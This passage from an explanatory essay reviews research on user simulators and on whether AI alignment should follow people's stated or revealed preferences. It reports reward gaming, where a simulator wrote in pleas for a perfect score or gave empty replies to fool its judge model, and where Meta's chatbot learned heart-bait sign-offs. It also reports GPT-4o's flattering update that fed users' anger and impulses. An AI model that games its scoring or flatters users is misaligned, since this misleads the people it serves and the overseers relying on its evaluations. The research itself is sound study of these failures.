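Simulated non-buyers resisted about half as often as real ones and deliberated nearly twice as often. They did not make up purchases, since 4.3% of both real and simulated messages were at the deciding stage. The average bias was +0.40 stages for non-buyers and only +0.09 for buyers. Chen concludes that the simulator reproduces buyers almost exactly, but the table shows that simulated buyers also deliberated too much. The results were similar with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, as either the simulator or the labeling model.

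### Telling the simulator that it may lose interest

An obvious remedy is to change the prompt. Chen told the simulator that real parents may be uninterested, impatient or curt, and that it should not fake interest to be polite. The last column below is calculated from Chen's figures, with buyers and non-buyers weighted by their shares of the 2,790 conversations (28% and 72%).

| Prompt | Bias for non-buyers | Bias for buyers | Difference | Bias for all customers |
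|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.40 | +0.09 | 0.30 | +0.31 |
| May lose interest | +0.10 | −0.19 | 0.29 | +0.02 |

The new prompt hardly changed the difference between the groups. Chen therefore argues that it only moved the error from non-buyers to buyers, and that prompting can't solve the problem.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because even a perfect simulator would show a difference between the groups. Suppose 100 parents have had identical conversations so far, and 30 of them will eventually buy. In their next message, 21 of the 70 non-buyers resist (30%), as do 3 of the 30 buyers (10%). A simulator given only the conversation can't distinguish buyers from non-buyers, so at best it will resist 24% of the time for both groups, which is less often than the real non-buyers and more often than the real buyers.

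The new prompt produced this pattern. Chen replies to this kind of objection that the simulator isn't short of information, because it sees the same conversation as the real parent. But the parent also knows how much money she has, what her daughter thinks of the idea, and whether she has already made up her mind.

The average bias over all customers avoids this problem, and it fell from +0.31 to +0.02. So the prompt may have worked much better than Chen believes. Or it might have made the simulator resist at the right rate but at random moments, which would give the same average. To tell which, a researcher could group the conversations by something the simulator can see, such as whether the parent has already refused once, and check the bias within each group.

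The finding about the standard prompt still holds despite this objection. When messages are weighted the same way for both groups, real parents resisted in about 22.5% of their messages and simulated parents in 13.5%. The simulator also resisted equally often when simulating buyers and non-buyers, although real non-buyers had probably shown some reluctance earlier.

Changing the prompt doesn't always help. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, as they had hoped, but it expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, and its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

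### How far to trust the sales study

The study is a single-author preprint about one company's customers. Outsiders can't check the raw conversations because the customer data is private. Parents in this setting often refuse indirectly out of politeness, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

The labels are another weak point because no person has checked them. A model might read a short message as resistance when the parent was only typing on a bus, and real parents probably write more short messages than simulated ones. Meshi and colleagues had shoppers rate their own satisfaction, and a model's ratings of the same conversations correlated with theirs at only about 0.17. Human observers did no better, so inferring people's feelings from text is a problem in general.

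The study's method also doesn't fully support its title. In each test, the simulator has to write the parent's next message at a point where the real parent sent one, so it can't stay silent. The study therefore measures how reluctant customers sound while they are still talking, but not whether simulated customers leave. Chen expects the errors to grow if the simulator runs a whole conversation, but hasn't tested this.

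Still, the main finding fits other evidence. Simulated shoppers on Amazon bought too often, and simulated users in activity logs were too active and too pleasant. The sales study adds a setting in which real people decided whether to spend their own money.

### What an assistant learns from an easy customer

Developers also use simulators to train assistants, scoring whole conversations instead of single replies. If simulated customers respond to a tactic more favorably than real customers would, the assistant will learn to overuse it.

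Chen sorted 595 of the parents' messages by what the sales agent had done just before. After a sales pitch, 45% of real parents' messages and 75% of simulated ones were at the considering stage. After a neutral question, the shares were about the same (3.5% and 4.7%). When the agent pushed for a decision, 19% of real messages and 11% of simulated ones showed resistance. Chen did not train an assistant on the simulator, but these results suggest that one rewarded for keeping customers interested would learn to pitch more and ask fewer questions. The danger would be smaller if the assistant were rewarded only for completed sales, because the simulator did not produce false purchases.

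Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, did train assistants, though for general conversation rather than sales. They trained copies of one small assistant against different simulators, keeping everything else the same. Some simulators were models instructed to role-play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on the users' side of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with AI assistants. The table shows how often each trained copy beat the original assistant, first in a test scored by other models and then with 283 people.

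| Simulator used in training | Wins, scored by models | Wins, judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-play, starting from a real user's first message | 59.9% | |
| Role-play with a persona, such as an impatient user | 61.3% | |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Training against the role-playing model raised the assistant's scores with that model, but people did not like the resulting assistant any more than the original. Training against the fine-tuned simulator produced an assistant that people preferred. Using a larger model for the role-play did not help, while a larger fine-tuned simulator raised the 68.4% to 75.0%. In the test scored by models, the choice of simulator mattered most for creative writing and made no clear difference for mathematics and coding, where the assistant mainly needs to get the answer right.

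This is good evidence that a simulator's realism affects the assistant people end up with. But the people were choosing which assistant they preferred, and their preferences, like other ratings, don't show which one helped them more.

### Simulators built from real conversations

The most direct way to address these criticisms is to build simulators from records of real people. *OdysSim* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) took models that had not yet been trained as assistants and trained them further, first on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public sources, including chat logs and online discussions, and then on specific tasks. When the resulting 8-billion-parameter model played the customer in τ-bench, its reactions scored 93.2 for similarity to people's, while people scored 93.5 when compared with each other. Its overall score was slightly lower than that of DeepSeek-V3.1, a general-purpose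 model.

The reaction score compares how often people and simulators use emotional or accusing words or change their plans, counted over all their messages regardless of timing. A score of 93.2 therefore shows that the model expresses frustration about as often as people do, but not that it does so when a real customer would.

Part of the training used a language model as the judge, and the simulator learned to exploit it. In one task about social interactions, the simulated people began to write in the dialogue that their relationship deserved a perfect score. This happened in 20 to 25% of cases until the researchers added a penalty. In another task, the judge subtracted points for mistakes, so the simulator gave replies such as "I'm fine", which contain nothing that could be marked wrong. An assistant trained against such a simulator could pick up errors from flawed scoring in both the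 simulator's training and its own.

*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations without training a model on them. GPT-4o read the messages of 7,275 WildChat users and wrote a profile of each, with instructions such as "repeat words for emphasis" and examples from the user's own messages. With these profiles, simulated users matched the real ones on 45.3% of a judge model's comparisons, up from 24.2% without them. On τ-bench, the profiles lowered the agent's success rate by an average of 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks. The effect depended heavily on which model played the customer, ranging from a fall of 15.5 points to a rise of 7.3. No people did the tasks in this study, so it can't show whether the lower averages are closer to the agent's success rate with real customers. The profiles also describe how people write, which may not predict what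 they do, such as whether they give up on a task.

Newer simulators sound even more human. In *TRACER* (2026), people read pairs of conversations and tried to identify the one with the real user. They succeeded over 98% of the time when the other user was a general-purpose model, but only 49.5% of the time, the same as guessing, when it was a small model trained to simulate users. On four tests of conversation, a 9-billion-parameter simulator in *MIMESIS* (2026) beat Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Recent general-purpose models still reveal too much of their goal in the first message and repeat themselves, according to *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), but most of the fine-tuned simulators in that study often wandered off the task. UserLM-2.0's conversations came closest to real ones.

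Simulators that learn from real chats can also learn when people stop writing, and the fine-tuned simulator that Suh and colleagues used can end a conversation. However, a chat log looks much the same whether Maria left because she got her answer or because she gave up. To teach a simulator the difference, a company would have to link its conversations to what customers did next, such as buying the filter, returning it or closing their accounts. The matchmaking records include this link, and Chen suggests training a simulator on them.

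## Whether alignment should aim at what people say or what they do

A model that predicts what people say better than what they do is defective only if what they do is the right thing to predict, as it is for a shop ordering stock. A developer who wants to align an assistant with its users, which means making it act in line with their values, first has to decide whether what users say or what they do is the better guide to those values.

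Abdel Haq and colleagues mention people who say that relationships matter more to them than income but choose higher-paying jobs over more fulfilling ones. If such a person asked an assistant to help her find work, it could look for well-paid jobs, because she had to give something up to make her past choices but not to state her preferences. It could look for jobs that leave time for her friends, because she may have taken her last job in a hurry. Or it could treat both her statements and her choices as evidence, and aim for what she would want if she were better informed or for an agreed standard of good career advice.

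### The case for going by choices

A revealed preference is one that economists infer from a person's choices. The usual argument for relying on choices is that a careless choice has consequences for the person who makes it. Ellis and Huang (2026) add in *Should I State or Should I Show?* that people often can't put what they want into words. In their example, a traveler tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, and the agent may pick a flight with an extremely long layover.

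The researchers tested this with 267 US adults. Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them. Claude Opus 4.5 used either the earlier choices or the instructions to predict the person's choices in 13 new pairs. The researchers paid out one randomly selected decision, made by either the person or Claude, so people had a reason to choose carefully and write useful instructions.

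Claude was right 74% of the time when given a person's earlier choices, 71% when given their instructions, and 65% when given no information about them. Two earlier choices were as useful as the instructions, as long as the choices weren't easy. When Claude wrote the instructions itself, based on the person's choices, it was right 73% of the time. So words could convey nearly everything the choices did, but people left some of it out. People also weren't clearly better than chance at telling which method suited them. Among those for whom one method worked better, 56% picked it.

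The experiment shows that people's choices can predict what they will choose next better than their instructions can. It can't establish that alignment should aim at choices, because Ellis and Huang scored both methods against later choices. They acknowledge that evaluation becomes harder when what people do really differs from what they say, for example because they give too much weight to the present.

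Inferring preferences from choices also requires an assumption about how people make mistakes. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common one in AI research, Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability of a choice c depend on its expected value to the person, U(c):

P(c) is proportional to e^(β × U(c))

The number β measures how reliably Maria picks the better option. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry formula that developers use for reward models. Suppose that at midnight she watches another video instead of going to bed 73% of the time. If β is 1, the video is worth one unit more to her than sleep. If β is −1, she tends to pick what she likes less, so the formula gives the same 73% when sleep is worth one unit more. Nobody thinks people generally choose this way, but Maria might at midnight. Her viewing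 record alone can't rule it out, though asking her the next morning might.

### An impulsive self and a deliberate self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model of this problem in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They illustrate it with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who judges only by the guest's behavior will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will move it away.

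In the model, a user has an impulsive self and a deliberate self, and she watches one item after another. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, and if it does, she keeps watching without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". If the impulsive self doesn't want another, the deliberate self decides whether to stay.

Each item is worth v to the deliberate self until she has had enough, which happens with probability 1 − q after each one. Later items are worth nothing to her. Every item also costs her W, the value of what she could be doing instead. The expected number of items she watches, T, and their expected net value to her deliberate self, S, are:

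T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items she wants to watch and the second covers those she watches after she has had enough. If the formula for S gives a negative value, the deliberate self never opens the app, so both T and S are zero.

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so Maria wants to watch ten videos on average and gains 0.5 from each. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its videos more moreish.

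| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched (T) | Value to the deliberate self (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

As p rises from 0 to 0.8, Maria watches 40% more videos and gets 80% less out of them. At 0.9 she quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". A platform that tracked only session length would see her sessions grow steadily longer and then see her leave, without knowing why.

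Session length can also rise for a good reason. If the platform found videos that held her deliberate self's interest for 14 videos instead of ten, with no moreishness, she would again watch 14, but S would be 7 instead of 1, so session length alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. Moreishness isn't always harmful either, because gripping videos may also be better. If each video's value rose by 0.4 × p, S would be 6 at p = 0.5, higher than with no moreishness.

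The platform in this model aims to make its users happy, so the harm comes from misreading their behavior, not from greed. Kleinberg and colleagues say that they treat the deliberate self's valuation as the right one, but someone who thinks an idle evening of videos is a good evening could object. The model also doesn't show how common the problem is. Finding that out requires asking real users about what they watch.

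### Ranking tweets by what people say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023) surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, such as by replying, retweeting or lingering. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

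The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the most recent tweets, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the tweets expressed | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

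Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so their behavior indicated that they preferred it. Their answers conflicted with their behavior mostly on politics. They slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but liked its political tweets less than the most recent ones.

The researchers then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. The analysis was exploratory, and nobody used the resulting feed. The feed contained less anger and partisanship than Twitter's selection, and readers felt happier about its tweets.

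But this ranking was less partisan almost entirely because it removed tweets from the reader's political opponents. It also reduced hostility toward the reader's own side, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. A platform that followed these stated preferences could show people fewer posts from their opponents but about as much hostility toward those opponents.

This drawback may be smaller on a real platform, which can choose from far more than 20 tweets and might find civil ones from the other side. Even with only 20, Milli and colleagues greatly reduced the hostility, without showing people more of their own side, by breaking ties in favor of less hostile tweets. Users had rated the tied tweets equally, so this improvement came from the researchers' own view of what a feed should contain.

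People may also give different answers when the question is about a whole feed. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When asked to design a feed for an invented person, the participants prioritized accuracy and diversity. The study can't show how common this gap is, because it excluded people who didn't have one. It's also easier to choose balanced news for someone else than for oneself. Still, the participants prioritized the diversity that users in Milli and colleagues' study gave up when they judged one tweet at a time.

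Results also depend on how researchers ask people what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people preferred a feed based on an interview with them 48% of the time and a baseline feed 29% of the time. When people stated their wishes in a more structured, manual way, they preferred the resulting feed 33% of the time and the baseline 28% of the time.

Behavior also depends on what the platform offers. *Compass* (2026) tested a feed that users could adjust by saying what they wanted to see more of. These users spent a larger share of their watch time on the kinds of videos they asked for than people using a comparison system did, partly because their feeds contained more of those videos. Watch time is an imperfect record of what people want because it also reflects what the platform showed them.

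### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A similar problem affected ChatGPT in April 2025, when about 500 million people were using it each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI began releasing on April 24. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

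OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't say how much of the effect came from the buttons. Changes to how the model used its memory of past conversations may have contributed.

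The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call". After two days of watching how people used the new version, the company changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday, April 28.

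Treating this as a failure of revealed behavior is too simple, because a thumbs-up is both an act that OpenAI records and a quick opinion that users can express without giving anything up. Someone who trusts behavior because it requires giving something up can dismiss thumbs-up data, and so can someone who trusts considered judgment. The A/B tests are harder to dismiss for the person who trusts behavior, since OpenAI says that such tests also look at usage patterns. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

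### What developers have done with such signals since

OpenAI said it would start testing for sycophancy before each release and would block a release over concerns about a model's behavior even if the A/B tests looked good. It didn't reject user feedback, but Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained on a similar signal, the heart that people can add to a reply from its chatbot. Meta trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart, and it predicted average behavior almost perfectly. Across ten versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to attract hearts, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often users gave them.

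They then trained the chatbot to score well on predicted hearts as well as on helpfulness and safety. The version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them in a live test, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell and its tone became bubblier. When the researchers pushed this training too far, the chatbot could learn to end its replies with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often gave hearts to close a conversation warmly. The reward model also sometimes penalized proper refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a reply that turns them down.

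Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so a 28% increase means about three more hearts for every 10,000 replies. That is very little evidence about whether the other replies got better. Han and colleagues advise developers to use hearts only alongside checks on helpfulness, safety and accuracy. They also report that users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be active a week or two later, but this may be because cheerful people who like chatbots tend to do both.

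OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users had done what they came for. It said OpenAI also tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, citing the New York Times, says that in October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and that the company wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

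Return visits are a better measure than session length because, in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the deliberate self decides whether to come back. But Maria's deliberate self comes back whenever a visit has any positive value to her. She returns when S is 1 just as she does when S is 5, so a company could lose most of the value it provides before return visits fell.

Developers can also raise return visits directly. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), rewarding replies that kept the conversation going raised the number of users still active after 30 days by 12%. Rewarding replies that users didn't ask the chatbot to redo raised it by 25%, and combining the two rewards raised it by 30%. Asking for another attempt is a fairly clear complaint, so the second reward may have improved the replies. The first may only have made users want more of them,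 and the number of returning users doesn't show which happened.

### Informed preferences and the good assistant

Tan and colleagues think that preferences of either kind are the wrong foundation for alignment, because people construct their preferences from their values and reasons, and often change them. It would be better to follow people's informed preferences than their current ones. An informed preference is what a person would want if she knew more or had thought harder. Chen and colleagues found that people's ratings were linked to reply length, which the survey of their priorities did not ask about. If Maria picks a long, incorrect reply because it looks thorough, her informed preference is for the shorter, correct one.

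Informed preferences don't solve everything, because people's preferences also change for reasons other than better information, such as getting used to what is available or to something addictive. An assistant that serves whatever its user currently wants may also change what she wants, and Tan and colleagues see no obvious way to separate acceptable changes from manipulation.

They propose aligning an assistant with the standards of its role. They say a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user wants. When her options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It puts her values ahead of her immediate requests when the two conflict, and it considers other people's interests. They argue that much existing training already works this way, whatever developers call it, because raters usually judge whether a reply is helpful,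 truthful or harmless, not whether they enjoy it.

Social media offers a partial test of using a standard as the target. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a two-month experiment that compared an engagement-ranked feed, a chronological feed, and one designed to show fewer toxic posts and more constructive ones. The researchers' feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. This suggests that a standard users didn't choose need not make a product worse for them, at least when few people would defend what it removes.

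Most standards are more contested than that. Tan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate them, which leaves open who takes part and what happens when they disagree. Developers would also have to learn the standards largely from what people say, so errors in people's judgments would still affect what assistants learn. If most raters don't notice a kind of discrimination, for example, an assistant that learns from them won't avoid it.

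A written standard also isn't enough unless someone tests whether models meet it. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but none of the company's tests before release measured it.

### What perfect predictions would get wrong

Even if a model could predict everything Maria would do with any version of an assistant, the developer would still have to choose which behaviour to aim for. The model would correctly predict that she would give a flattering reply a thumbs-up, watch 14 videos and come back the next day, as well as whether she would install a water filter. If the developer chose session length, they could use the model to find the most moreish videos that Maria would still come back for. Her deliberate self would get nothing from those videos, as Kleinberg and colleagues prove for the case where only moreishness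 changes. In the example, she would watch 15 videos with a value of zero, so better predictions would make the outcome worse.

A perfect model of a person's judgments would repeat that person's mistakes. The software developers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower, so a model that predicted their opinions perfectly would have recommended the AI tools. Such a model would also give conflicting advice if people want one thing from each tweet and another from the whole feed.

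A developer could avoid some of these mistakes by predicting a later judgment, such as what Maria will say about a reply three months later, after she has had her water tested. That judgment is closer to an informed preference, and researchers can check it, which they can't do with an informed preference. But the assistant can still influence it, since someone who has used a flattering assistant for three months may have come to like flattery.

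No one can check whether a model correctly predicts fully informed preferences, because there is no record of what a person would choose if fully informed. Predictions of a person's welfare can't be checked either, unless people first agree on how to measure it. Those who want alignment to aim at informed preferences or welfare therefore still have to use what people say and do as evidence, and argue about which to believe in each case.

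A developer who lets Maria's considered judgment set the goal still needs to predict her behavior. If she says she wants less lead in her water, that is a good reason to aim for it. But the success of a reply depends on whether she buys the filter, installs it and remembers to change the cartridge. The developer can't learn this from a model that predicts only what she would say about the reply.
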